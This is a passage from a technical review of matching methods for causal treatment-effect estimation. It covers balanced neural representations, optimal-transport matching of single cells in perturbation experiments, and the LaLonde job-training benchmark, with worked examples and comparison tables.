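The balanced network had the lowest individual errors, but BART did slightly better on average effects. The treatment also enters the two networks at different points, so balancing may not explain the whole gap in error. Johansson and colleagues tested this on IHDP by varying $\alpha$ within the balanced network, and the error was lowest near $\alpha = 1$.

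### Five ways to choose the matches

To keep the information that separates high outcomes from low ones, Li and Fu sort the observed outcomes into a few ordered categories, then find a nonlinear projection that draws examples in the same category together and pushes distant categories apart. An MMD penalty keeps the treatment and control groups similar. They then pair each treated example with the nearest control in the projected space. Because the estimate depends on the settings, they try several settings and take the median estimate.

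On IHDP, their estimate of the average effect on the treated had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.18 for Euclidean matching on the original covariates. Matching on random projections, which use no outcomes, also had an error of 0.16.

Taking the categories from both groups together can bias the estimate towards zero. If a treatment adds $\tau$ to everyone's outcome, the average observed outcome at covariates $x$ is $\mu_0(x) + \tau e(x)$, where $\mu_0$ is the average untreated outcome and $e$ is the propensity score. Suppose the space keeps only this number. A treated example $x$ and a control $x'$ that agree on it give the estimate

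$$\tau\left[1 - \big(e(x) - e(x')\big)\right]$$

With propensity scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the estimate is half the true effect. Defining the categories from the controls alone would avoid this.

*Perfect Match* (Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen, 2018) uses matching to train a network. For each example in a training batch, it adds one example from every other treatment group, chosen at random from the six with the closest propensity scores. The network has shared layers followed by a separate output for each treatment. The trained network predicts the missing outcomes, so no single match determines an estimate.

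Perfect Match can tolerate unlike pairs better than ordinary propensity matching because its matching mainly changes how often each kind of patient appears in training. If an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old have the same propensity score, the published algorithm adds the younger patient to the batch with that patient's own covariates and outcome, so the network isn't trained to predict the younger patient's outcome from the older patient's covariates.

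On IHDP, Perfect Match had an individual error of 0.84. The same network had an error of 1.32 without matching and 0.88 with a Wasserstein penalty, which wasn't significantly different from Perfect Match's error. In a version of News with 16 devices, the error was 20.2 with Perfect Match, 21.2 without matching and 20.9 with the penalty. Matching on the covariates, or on 50 summary dimensions for News, worked about as well as matching on the propensity score.

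Neural score matching does nearly the opposite of balancing, because it trains a network to predict the treatment, which preserves the differences between the groups. Clivio and colleagues tested it by matching each treated example to the nearest control, using the five numbers in the network's first layer. In simulations based on 4,802 people from a study of pregnancy and child development (the ACIC 2016 benchmark), the error on new examples was 0.92, compared with 0.99 for matching on the original 82 covariates and 1.01 for matching on the network's propensity score.

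On the News training data, the error was 0.07 for neural score matching, 0.08 for matching on principal components (a standard way to summarise many variables), 0.10 for random matching and 0.51 for matching on raw word counts. The raw counts probably did badly because short articles have low counts for every word, which puts them fairly close to everything else. A few short articles may then serve as matches for many long ones. The low error for random matching suggests that confounding has little influence on the average effect in this benchmark.

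*Causal Matching using Random Hyperplane Tessellations* (Dalvi, Ashtekar and Honavar, 2024) cuts the covariate space with thousands of random planes, without any training. It represents each example as a list of zeros and ones recording which side of each plane the example falls on, then matches it to the example in the other group whose list differs in the fewest places. If the angle between two examples is 36 degrees, about 20% of the planes through the origin separate them. Random variation in that share is about 4 percentage points with 100 planes and 0.4 with 10,000. The method also uses planes shifted away from the origin, so that the lists reflect straight-line distance as well as angle.

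With 10,000 random planes, the individual error on News fell from 4.2 for the raw counts to 3.1. Two neural networks did better, at 2.6 and 2.3, but took about 39 minutes on a GPU, while the random planes took 16 minutes on a CPU. The planes brought no improvement on IHDP.

The random planes preserve the original geometry, so they can't separate confounders from irrelevant variation. Their advantage on News may come from using angles, which don't change when an article uses every word twice as often. Matching the raw counts by cosine similarity would test this, but Dalvi and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

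Pradier and González (2025), in *Beyond Flatland*, change how they measure distance. Their method, GeoMatching, reduces the covariates to a few dimensions and measures the shortest path between two examples, with a high cost for crossing regions that contain little data. On a sheet rolled into a spiral, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The cost of moving in direction $j$ at location $z$ is

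$$G_{jj}(z) = \left(\sum_i w_i(z)\,(z_{ij}-z_j)^2 + \rho\right)^{-1}$$

where the weights $w_i$ are large for nearby data points and $\rho$ is a small constant. Far from the data all the weights are close to zero, so the cost rises towards $1/\rho$. The approach assumes that treatment effects vary smoothly along the surface where the data lie.

GeoMatching estimated average effects most accurately on simulated data shaped like such a spiral, and outliers affected it less than they affected other matching methods in a test with recorded human movements. On IHDP, Pradier and González report errors of 1.12 for GeoMatching after principal components, 1.14 for matching by straight-line distance in the same space, and 1.13 for the original covariates. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

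The next table compares each method with nearest-neighbour matching on the original covariates from the same paper. Errors in different rows aren't comparable.

| Method | Type of effect | IHDP, original covariates | IHDP, method | News, original covariates | News, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced nonlinear representations | Average | 0.18 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Perfect Match | Individual | 6.66 | 0.84 | 18.1 | 16.8 |
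| Neural score matching | Average | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Random planes | Individual | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GeoMatching | Average | 1.13 | 1.12 | – | – |

On IHDP, only Perfect Match did much better than matching on the original covariates, and much of that improvement came from its outcome network. IHDP has just 25 covariates, 16 of them binary, so ordinary matching already works fairly well. Compressing the covariates helps more on News, partly because the dataset's creators generated both treatment and outcome from 50 topic weights.

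### How the simulation affects the results

Even among the tests of average effects, the errors in the table for matching by straight-line distance on the original IHDP covariates range from 0.14 to 1.13. The papers use different simulated outcomes, scales and definitions of the average effect. Clivio and colleagues rescaled the outcomes because a few extreme simulations otherwise gave every method very high errors. In the results of Schwab and colleagues, the standard deviation of the IHDP error is often larger than its mean (for BART, the standard deviation is 4.0 and the mean is 2.6), so a few simulations can determine how the methods rank.

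Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, criticised IHDP and ACIC 2016 on similar grounds, arguing that the simulations favour some algorithms over others. The two versions of News suggest how much the choice of simulation can affect a comparison. In the original, the balanced network's individual error was about 40% below that of linear regression. Schwab and colleagues changed the outcome formula, and in their two-device version the best and worst of the main methods differed by only about 10%. In that version they also measured errors against noisy outcomes, so every score includes noise that no method could predict.

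Simulated outcomes also make tuning unrealistically easy. Johansson and colleagues chose their settings on separate simulations with known counterfactuals, and acknowledged that this is impossible with real data. Pradier and González chose the main setting of GeoMatching by minimising the error in the estimated average effect on the training data, which also requires knowing the true effect. Schwab and colleagues used a more realistic procedure. They estimated each example's effect by taking the missing outcome from its nearest neighbour, then chose the network whose predicted effects were closest to these estimates. On IHDP, this measure of closeness tracked the true error better than the prediction error on observed outcomes did.

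Schwab and colleagues also strengthened the confounding by raising $\kappa$ from 5 to 20 in a version of News with eight devices. They report that Perfect Match coped with strong confounding better than the other methods. But their simulation assigns devices according to the simulated outcomes, including their random noise. If chance makes one device's unscaled outcome 0.1 higher than another's, the odds of receiving it are 2.7 times as high at $\kappa = 10$ and 7.4 times as high at $\kappa = 20$. This noise is a hidden confounder, so no method can remove all the confounding by balancing the word counts. Raising $\kappa$ therefore strengthens both recorded and unrecorded confounding.

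### How balancing can erase the confounder

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to every severely ill patient and to no one else. Without the drug, severe patients stay 20 days and mild patients 10. The drug shortens every stay by 5 days. The data then contain treated patients who stayed 15 days and untreated patients who stayed 10.

In these data, knowing a patient's treatment is the same as knowing their severity, so a representation with the same distribution in both groups can't contain any information about severity. It might keep eye colour instead, and a matcher would then pair patients by eye colour and conclude that the drug adds 5 days. A check on the original covariates would reveal the lack of overlap, but the same check in the balanced space would not.

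The prediction error doesn't prevent this, because the predictor $h$ receives the treatment as an input and can predict 15 days for treated patients and 10 for untreated ones without information about their severity. The nearest-neighbour term is zero too, because every patient's nearest neighbour in the other group has the outcome that $h$ predicts. If the groups are the same size, the objective can reach zero while the estimated effect is wrong by 10 days.

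If severity only partly determines treatment, dropping severity makes the predictions worse. Suppose half the patients are severe, a share $q$ of the severe patients receive the drug, and the same share of the mild patients don't receive it. The prediction error in the table is the average absolute error, as in the objective.

| $q$ | Added prediction error without severity | Difference between groups in share of severe patients | Bias in the estimated effect |
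|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 days | 0 points | 0 days |
| 75% | 2.5 days | 50 points | 5 days |
| 90% | 1 day | 80 points | 8 days |
| 99% | 0.1 days | 98 points | 9.8 days |
| 100% | 0 days | 100 points | 10 days |

Stronger confounding makes severity less useful for predicting the observed outcomes and increases the balance penalty for keeping it. A value of $\alpha$ that is safe at 75% could therefore remove severity at 99%, where losing it is more harmful.

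A network can also reduce the penalty by keeping severity but scaling it down. The predictor can scale it back up, so its predictions may lose little accuracy. But a matcher uses distances in this representation, where a large difference in severity may now count for less than a small difference in something irrelevant.

Balancing is much safer if the information that separates the treated and control groups has little to do with the outcome. Li and Fu's simulation with 100 covariates is close to this case. Five covariates determine the treatment, so overlap fails on the full set of covariates. These five also affect the outcome, but through different formulas, so treated and control examples can still have similar expected outcomes without treatment. Balanced matching had the lowest error of the seven methods they compared, and did best with five dimensions.

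### Conditions and bounds for the lost confounding

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, give two conditions for a valid representation:

$$\tau^x(x) = \tau^\phi(\Phi(x)), \qquad \tau^\phi(\phi) = \mu_1^\phi(\phi) - \mu_0^\phi(\phi)$$

Here $\tau^x(x)$ is the average effect for patients with covariates $x$, and $\tau^\phi(\phi)$ is the average effect for patients with representation $\phi$. The quantities $\mu_1^\phi$ and $\mu_0^\phi$ are the average observed outcomes of treated and untreated patients with that representation.

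If the first equation fails, the representation groups together patients who respond differently, but the estimate can still be correct for the group as a whole, as with matching on a true propensity score. If the second equation fails, comparing treated and untreated patients with the same representation gives a wrong estimate even for the group. Melnychuk and colleagues call this representation-induced confounding bias.

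A representation is valid if we can recover all the covariates from it, or if it discards only noise and instruments (variables that affect the treatment and influence the outcome only through the treatment). Discarding a confounder generally violates both conditions. A representation that perfectly predicts both potential outcomes is an exception, but an analyst can't verify this without the missing outcomes.

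To bound the bias, Melnychuk and colleagues compare the odds of treatment given the covariates with the odds given the representation. They find a number $\Gamma(\phi)$ such that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma(\phi)} \le \frac{\pi_0^\phi(\phi)}{\pi_1^\phi(\phi)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1^x(x)}{\pi_0^x(x)} \le \Gamma(\phi)$$

for every $x$ with representation $\phi$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of being treated and untreated. If $\Gamma = 1$, the representation has kept all the information about treatment. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, an expert has to guess this number because the confounder is unrecorded. Here the covariates are on record, so the analyst can estimate it.

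If the representation loses severity in the hospital with $q = 90\%$, every patient appears to have even odds of treatment. Given severity, the odds are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so $\Gamma = 9$. Among the treated, 90% stayed 15 days and 10% stayed 5 days, for an average of 14 days. To get the lower bound, the shortest 10% of stays are weighted by 5 and the rest by 5/9, which lowers the average to 10 days. The corresponding upper bound for untreated patients is 15 days.

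The full calculation puts the effect between −5 and +3.9 days. Simple matching would give +3, and the true effect is −5. The interval contains zero, so the analyst cannot conclude that the drug is harmful. As $q$ approaches 100%, $\Gamma$ grows without limit and the data place no useful bound on the effect unless something else limits the length of a stay.

The bounds can be wider than necessary, because $\Gamma$ also rises when a representation loses an instrument, even though losing it causes no bias. The bounds also depend on an accurate estimate of the propensity score from all the original covariates, which is hard to get when there are thousands of covariates.

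### Balancing helped on one benchmark and hurt on another

Melnychuk and colleagues tested how often a policy of treating everyone whose estimated effect is positive makes the wrong decision. One of their datasets, HC-MNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits as covariates, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table gives error rates for their smallest representations, which have 7 dimensions for HC-MNIST and 5 for IHDP.

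| Training | HC-MNIST | IHDP |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| MMD, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| MMD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Wasserstein, $\alpha = 1$ | 24.6% | 1.9% |
| Wasserstein, $\alpha = 2$ | 31.7% | 2.0% |

On HC-MNIST, a strong Wasserstein penalty nearly tripled the error, and nearest-neighbour regression on the original pixels had a lower error, 22.3%. With 78 dimensions allowed, the error at $\alpha = 2$ was still 31.8%. This is consistent with the balance penalty removing useful information even when the representation has enough dimensions to keep it.

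On IHDP, every penalty in the table reduced the error. The groups differ because Hill removed children according to their mothers' race, which Li and Fu exclude from the covariates used to simulate outcomes. Much of the information that balancing removes may therefore be harmless to lose. An analyst with real data doesn't know whether the groups differ for a similar reason, so success on IHDP is weak evidence that balancing is safe elsewhere.

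Penalising lost information directly had mixed results. Melnychuk and colleagues added a term that favours representations from which a network can reconstruct the covariates. In a simulation with two covariates and a two-dimensional representation, this reduced the error from 9.8% to 5.6%. On HC-MNIST with a 7-dimensional representation, the error rose slightly to 12.2%.

They also used the bounds to postpone a decision whenever the interval for the effect contained zero. For the Wasserstein penalty with $\alpha = 1$ on HC-MNIST, the error among the remaining decisions fell from 24.6% to 14.1%. The error also fell in most other settings, but in one it rose from 16.0% to 35.3%. Any rule that postpones difficult cases is likely to bring some improvement. A stronger test would postpone the same number of decisions by choosing the patients whose estimated effects are closest to zero, and compare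 the two error rates.

### Separate spaces for treated and control patients

A single space may be a poor compromise because matching treated patients requires different information from matching controls. A treated patient needs a control with the same prognostic score, or expected outcome without the drug, while a control needs a treated patient with the same expected outcome on the drug. Suppose severity determines how long patients stay without the drug, while kidney function also matters for those who take it. An analyst can match the treated patients on severity alone, but needs both variables to match the controls.

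An asymmetric approach would train one representation on the controls' outcomes and use it to find controls for treated patients. It would train a second on the treated patients' outcomes and use it to find treated patients for controls. Each space could then have fewer dimensions, which makes close matches easier to find. Training each representation on only one group's outcomes also avoids the bias towards zero that arises when both groups' outcomes define the space.

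Using separate representation spaces can't make up for missing overlap between treated and control patients. If the hospital treats every severe patient, all the controls are mild, and their outcomes contain no evidence that severity matters. A representation trained on them could drop severity without predicting those outcomes any worse.

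## Matching cells in perturbation experiments

Researchers can split a population of cells at random, expose one half to a drug or a virus, and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell with single-cell RNA sequencing. But sequencing destroys the cell, so they can't measure the same cell both with and without the treatment.

A random split is enough to estimate the average effect, while matching helps estimate how the effect varies from cell to cell. If a drug raises a gene's activity by 1 unit on average, the drug may have raised it by 1 in every cell, or by 2 in half of the cells and not at all in the others.

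Measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, but *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* describes a way to extract RNA without killing it. The researchers used this method to profile individual macrophages (a kind of immune cell) before and after exposure to a bacterial toxin. This only partly solves the problem, because the difference between the two measurements includes any change that would have happened without the toxin.

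### How CINEMA-OT decides what to match on

A cell's type and its stage in the division cycle influence both its gene activity and its response to a drug. For example, the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil acts on cells that are copying their DNA. We would like to match cells on type and cycle stage, but the activity of a single gene can reflect both a cell's type and its response. If we match on all genes, we will tend to pair an infected cell that has a strong antiviral response with an uninfected cell that happens to have high antiviral activity, and the infection will seem to have little effect.

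Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to separate the two in *Causal identification of single-cell experimental perturbation effects with CINEMA-OT*. Their method first applies independent component analysis, which describes each cell's gene activity as a weighted sum of components that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. They suggest 20 to 50 components for large datasets. One component might follow the division cycle and another the antiviral response.

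The method then tests whether each component depends on the treatment, using Chatterjee's rank coefficient. To compute it, sort all $n$ cells by their value on the component and count how often neighbouring cells in this order differ in treatment. If the count is $S$ and the groups are equally large, the coefficient is approximately

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{2S}{n}$$

If the component is unrelated to the treatment, about half of the neighbouring pairs differ in treatment and $\xi$ is near 0. $\xi$ is near 1 when the component separates the groups completely, because only one neighbouring pair then differs. CINEMA-OT discards components with $\xi$ above a cutoff and matches cells on the rest.

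A high cutoff keeps components that contain part of the treatment's effect, so the matches hide some of that effect. A low one can discard real confounders, and if it is low enough, the method matches cells only by broad type. Dong and colleagues used cutoffs between 0.05 and 0.75.

They prove that, with an ideal test, this procedure can identify the confounders if the confounders are independent of the treatment and the components combine linearly.

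### Optimal transport and nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour matching lets many cells share one match. Optimal transport instead requires every cell to be used equally, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. If $M_{ij}$ is the weight that connects untreated cell $i$ to treated cell $j$, it solves

$$\min_{M \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,d(x_i,x_j)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j M_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_0}, \quad \sum_i M_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_1}$$

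where $d$ is the distance between the cells' remaining components, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of untreated and treated cells. CINEMA-OT adds a term that spreads each cell's weight over several matches, which makes the problem faster to solve. The estimated effect on an untreated cell is the weighted average of its matches minus its own gene activity. Spreading the weight has the same trade-off as raising K in Top-K matching. Dong and colleagues warn that too much of it can make differences between kinds of cell look like effects of the treatment.

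Using every cell equally helps if all the treated cells have shifted slightly, perhaps because of a technical difference between batches. Suppose untreated cells lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some component, and their treated counterparts at 4, 5, 6 and 7. The treated cell at 4 is the nearest to all four untreated cells, but optimal transport correctly pairs 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and so on.

The same rule forces mismatches when the groups contain different proportions of cell types. Suppose the untreated group has 5 T cells and 5 monocytes, while the treated group has 2 T cells and 8 monocytes because the drug kills some T cells and makes monocytes multiply. A gene's activity is 4 in untreated T cells and 10 in untreated monocytes, and the drug raises both by 1. The treated T cells can take only two fifths of the untreated T cells' weight, so the other three fifths must go to treated monocytes.

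| | True effect | Nearest neighbour | Optimal transport | Optimal transport without cell type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Monocytes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The last column shows the result if the dependence test discards cell type. With many cells in these proportions, a component that records cell type has a coefficient of about 0.10, so a cutoff of 0.05 would remove it. Matching then compares each untreated cell with the average treated cell.

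The two averages of 2.8 are no coincidence. Because the totals are fixed,

$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(y_j - y_i) = \bar y_{\text{treated}} - \bar y_{\text{untreated}}$$

for any choice of $M$ that satisfies them, where $y$ is the gene's activity. Optimal transport with equal weights therefore always returns the plain difference between the groups as its average effect, however good the matching space is. That is the right answer if the groups have the same mixture of cells. If they don't, the method corrects none of the confounding in the average, and can only change how the effect is divided among the cells.

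### Removing cells from half of the clusters

Differential abundance is biologists' term for a difference between the groups in their mixture of cells. Dong and colleagues studied it with simulated data. Each dataset had 5,000 cells in two to five states, with 1,000 genes that reflected a cell's state and 500 that reflected its response. They varied the imbalance by changing the fraction of treated cells they kept in half of the clusters. The fractions were 1 (no imbalance), 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 (those kinds of cell are missing from the treated group).

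With no imbalance, CINEMA-OT was the best of the compared methods at mixing the two groups after removing the treatment effect, and at attributing different responses to cell state or to hidden factors. The original method worked better than its reweighted version at fractions of 0.75 and above, but the reweighted version was better at attribution at 0.5 and below.

A calculation for clusters of equal size suggests why. The second column of the table shows how much of the untreated cells' weight in the thinned clusters must move to other clusters. The third shows the dependence coefficient for a component that records only whether a cell is in a thinned cluster.

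| Fraction kept | Weight sent to other clusters | Dependence on treatment | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | Original |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0.005 | Original |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.03 | Reweighted |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.09 | Reweighted |
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | Reweighted |

Moderate imbalance forces a few bad pairs. At 0.25 and 0, the component also exceeds the cutoff of 0.05 that Dong and colleagues used in these simulations, so the method may discard the confounder it needs. The confounder now depends on the treatment, which is why they say that differential abundance violates their first assumption.

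The simulations favoured the method because state and response affected separate sets of genes, whereas in real cells one gene often reflects both. The scores also don't measure the error of the estimated effect in each cell.

A test on real lung cancer cells came closer to checking the matches. The cells had received a cancer drug with varying doses of acetate, citrate and pyruvate, nutrients that should alter the drug's effect. A good method should pair cells with similar nutrient levels without using the doses. CINEMA-OT did this best, as measured by a score that combined how well the two drug groups mixed with how well the nutrient groups were preserved. The score can detect a cell paired with one from the wrong nutrient group, but not a wrong pair within the same group.

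### Reweighting the cells

The reweighted version, CINEMA-OT-W, makes the mixtures equal before looking for confounders:

1. It replaces the position of each treated cell with the average position of its 20 nearest untreated cells.
2. It clusters these aligned treated cells together with the untreated ones.
3. In each cluster, it randomly drops cells from the larger group until both groups are the same size.
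4. It runs the component analysis and the dependence test on the cells that remain, then matches either those cells or the full dataset.

In the example with T cells and monocytes, this would leave 2 T cells and 5 monocytes in each group. Matching the remaining cells then gives an effect of 1 for each cell type.

The result depends on how the cells are clustered. If the T cells and monocytes fall into a single cluster, it contains 10 untreated and 10 treated cells, so the method drops none and the original error returns. If the clusters are very small, chance differences in size cause the method to discard cells needlessly. Dong and colleagues say that choosing the right resolution may require prior biological knowledge. Users can also supply cell types as weights, as Dong and colleagues did for their own immune cell data. The first step also looks for neighbours before the treatment's effect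 has been removed, so a treated cell that responded strongly may be matched with the wrong untreated cells.

Dong and colleagues advise using the reweighted version only when necessary. Their theory no longer applies when there is differential abundance, and they warn that any existing method may then be less able to identify some kinds of response. If a change in the mixture is itself the effect of interest, they recommend tools built to detect it, such as Milo. *Pertpy* (Heumos, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a software package for perturbation experiments, includes both Milo and CINEMA-OT, so an analyst can easily test for a change in abundance before matching.

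Another option is unbalanced optimal transport, which relaxes the fixed totals but requires the analyst to choose by how much. *Optimal transport fate mapping resolves T cell differentiation dynamics across tissues* uses it to follow immune cells over time.

No weighting can help if the drug kills a particular kind of cell. The counterfactual for an untreated cell of that kind is a dead cell, but it can only be matched to a survivor, which differs from it in the trait that determines whether the drug kills a cell.

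Treatment can also change a cell's type. Dong and colleagues exposed miniature airways grown from human cells to a common cold virus and cigarette smoke. Under the combined exposure, developing ciliated cells had unusually high activity in genes normally associated with secretory cells. As they point out, ciliated cells may have become more like secretory cells, or secretory cells may have become more like ciliated ones. The two possibilities imply different pairs of treated and control cells, so matching them requires assuming one of the two.

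### Matching by rank in scDRP

*scDRP* (Sun, Stojanov and Zhang, October 2026) proposed a method that allows nonlinear relationships. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each cell's gene activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Some of these numbers represent the cell's identity, which the treatment doesn't change, and the rest represent its response. Training penalises dependence between the two sets of numbers among cells of the same type. Independence within each cell type is a weaker assumption than CINEMA-OT's, because it allows cell type to influence the response. If the cell types are unknown, the method only partly separates identity from response.

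Sun and colleagues then use optimal transport with the cost

$$\alpha\,\|u_i - u_j\|^2 + \beta\,\|r_i - r_j\|^2$$

where $u$ is a cell's identity and $r$ its response, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term favours pairs of similar cells. The second may look like a mistake, since the usual rule is never to match on anything the treatment may have affected. Suppose three untreated T cells have response levels of 1, 2 and 4, and three treated ones have 5, 7 and 8. The nearest treated level is 5 for all of them, so nearest-neighbour matching would estimate effects of 4, 3 and 1, which is too low on average. Optimal transport has to use all three treated cells. In one dimension the cheapest way to do so is to pair the lowest with the lowest, the middle with the middle, and the highest with the highest, which gives effects of 4, 5 and 4.

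This is correct if the treatment preserves ranks, meaning that the T cell with the highest response level before treatment would also have the highest level after it. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes this assumption and matches on identity alone, which Sun and colleagues say is similar to CINEMA-OT. They report very poor results for this setting. In the example, all three T cells have the same identity, so each would be compared with the treated average of 6.7. The average effect would still be right, but the predicted treated cells would lack the variation found among the real ones.

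To test estimates for individual cells, Sun and colleagues simulated five cell types under five perturbations, with 20 repetitions of each setting. They generated every cell both with and without treatment, then kept only the untreated version of a random half and the treated version of the rest. scDRP estimated individual effects accurately with or without cell type labels. CINEMA-OT did poorly on these nonlinear data. scGen, which applies an average shift to all cells, estimated the average effect for each cell type fairly well but individual effects poorly.

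But the simulation guaranteed that ranks would persist, because the treatment shifted the response of all cells of a type by the same amount. For such a shift, the true pairing also minimizes the total squared distance. When Sun and colleagues gave the matching step the true identities and responses, it recovered every pair within each cell type. This confirms that the step works as intended, but it had to succeed under these conditions. Learning the two representations is harder, and scDRP recovered most of the pairing when it had to learn them. The random split also gave both groups the same mixture of cells, so the simulation doesn't test differential abundance. When cell types are known, scDRP matches within each type, which at least prevents a shortage of T cells in one group from forcing the other group's T cells to pair with monocytes.

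Rank preservation is a common assumption. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), it follows from any model in which an outcome is a function of its causes plus a noise term that stays the same in the counterfactual. *LIBERTy* used such equations to generate its texts. Cells may not preserve rank, however. Those with the most antiviral activity beforehand might resist infection altogether and therefore end up with less antiviral activity than their neighbours.

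### Why correct averages don't validate the pairs

On four real datasets, Sun and colleagues compared the predicted treated cells with the observed ones, using both the average activity of each gene and the whole distribution. scDRP did best in nearly every comparison. These results support its predictions for groups of cells much more strongly than its counterfactuals for individual cells, as the three T cells show.

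| Level without treatment | With treatment, ranks preserved | Effect | With treatment, ranks reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

The treated group contains levels of 5, 7 and 8 either way, so comparing groups cannot distinguish the two cases. Even a random one-to-one pairing would reproduce the treated group perfectly, because the predictions would be the observed treated cells in a different order. *DRIFT* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) makes the same point about its model, which also separates identity from response. Any pairing used to train that model maps the untreated population onto the treated one, and the choice of pairing only determines which untreated cell is matched to which treated cell.

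The possible error can be large. If response levels have standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, the individual effects have standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a cell's level without treatment and its level with treatment. The data never reveal $\rho$, because no cell has both measurements. For normally distributed levels, rank preservation means $\rho = 1$, so every cell has the same effect. If $\rho$ is really 0.5, the estimate for a typical cell is wrong by $\sigma$, and if it is 0, by $1.4\sigma$. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) describes the general situation. Without hidden confounding, the data determine the distribution of each potential outcome but only set bounds on how the two go together, and rank preservation is the upper bound.

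Sun and colleagues call their choice conservative because it makes the individual effects as small as possible overall. It also makes them as similar to each other as the data allow. The choice is therefore cautious for claiming that responses vary, but not for claiming that a drug harms no cells.

Agreement with group averages is more informative when the groups are small. If a method predicts the right average for T cells and for monocytes separately, it can't have swapped the two types' responses, provided that the treatment doesn't change a cell's type. The remaining uncertainty is about cells within a type, where $\sigma$ is smaller. A wrong average shows that something in the method has failed.

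Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid pairs entirely in *SCALE*. They train a model to predict the treated population from the untreated one, and argue that a model trained on artificial pairs may learn the pairing rule instead of the treatment's effect. A researcher choosing which drug to test next may need only the predicted population.

Checking the pairs themselves requires a different experiment, one that measures the same cells at both times. *Differentiable Cost-Parameterized Monge Map Estimators* (2024) used nine cells that Live-seq had measured this way, among 121 earlier and 72 later measurements. Some of the optimal transport maps disagreed with the nine real trajectories, even though those trajectories had been used to learn the cost of moving between cell states. Nine cells are too few to rank methods, but they show that a reasonable-looking map can be wrong about individual cells.

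Researchers can get more data by inserting a unique DNA sequence, called a barcode, into each cell, which all its descendants inherit. *CloneOT* (Chen, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses these families of cells, called clones, to learn a transport cost that keeps each clone together. In 14 comparisons on cancer cells, its method predicted the responses of clones, including those absent from training, better than five other methods. The other methods had no access to the barcodes during training, so part of the advantage comes from better data. The scores compare clones rather than single cells, although a clone is a much finer group than a cell type.

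A cell's sister is probably the closest available substitute for its counterfactual. *Tracing back primed resistance in cancer via sister cells* barcoded cancer cells, let most of them divide once, and split the population so that sisters usually ended up in different halves. It sequenced one half before treatment and treated the other. A similar experiment could test rank preservation by sequencing treated and untreated sisters at the same time and checking whether their ranks agree. Because sisters aren't identical, the experiment would also need untreated pairs to show how well ranks agree without any drug.

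## Studies of real data, with and without a randomized comparison

Researchers can't directly check a single match between people or documents, because these have no sister cells. They can check an average effect if someone has run a randomized trial of the same treatment. They keep the trial's treatment group, replace its control group with people from another source, and see whether matching gives the same average effect as the trial.

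### A job-training programme

The best-known check uses the National Supported Work programme, which in the 1970s provided up to 12 months of training to Americans who had trouble finding jobs, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and school dropouts. The evaluation followed about 6,600 people, roughly half of them randomly assigned to a control group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyses the data and traces four decades of work on them.

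The economist Robert LaLonde started this work in 1986 with data from a randomized trial of job training. The trial showed that training raised the men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's 425 male controls with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The CPS men had earned about $14,000 in 1975 and the PSID men about $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the participants. He adjusted for these differences with the regression methods of the time, but many of his estimates were large and negative, and they varied widely with the choice of model.

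Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They recovered LaLonde's data from old tapes and kept the men with information on 1974 earnings, which left 185 of the 297 participants. For these men, the trial's estimate of the program's effect was $1,794. Grouping and matching by propensity score gave similar estimates, which Dehejia and Wahba credited to using only the survey men who resembled the participants.

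Their success depended on the sample. When Imbens and Xu applied modern methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, without 1974 earnings, most estimates were negative. Smith and Todd had reported similar patterns in 2001 and 2005.

Imbens and Xu also compared nine adjustment methods on Dehejia and Wahba's sample, using ten covariates, including earnings in 1974 and 1975.

| Comparison group | Trial's answer | Plain difference | Adjusted estimates |
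|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, everyone | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive |
| CPS, after trimming | $1,911 | $1,483 | Centred near the trial's answer |
| PSID, everyone | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, after trimming | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Trimming changes the trial's estimate because it removes some participants from the comparison. On the full CPS sample, nearest-neighbour matching with five matches per participant and a regression correction came closest to the trial's estimate. On the trimmed PSID sample, all the adjusted estimates were negative while the trial's was $306, so agreement between methods can mislead. But that sample is small, and neither the $306 nor its difference from the adjusted estimates is statistically significant.

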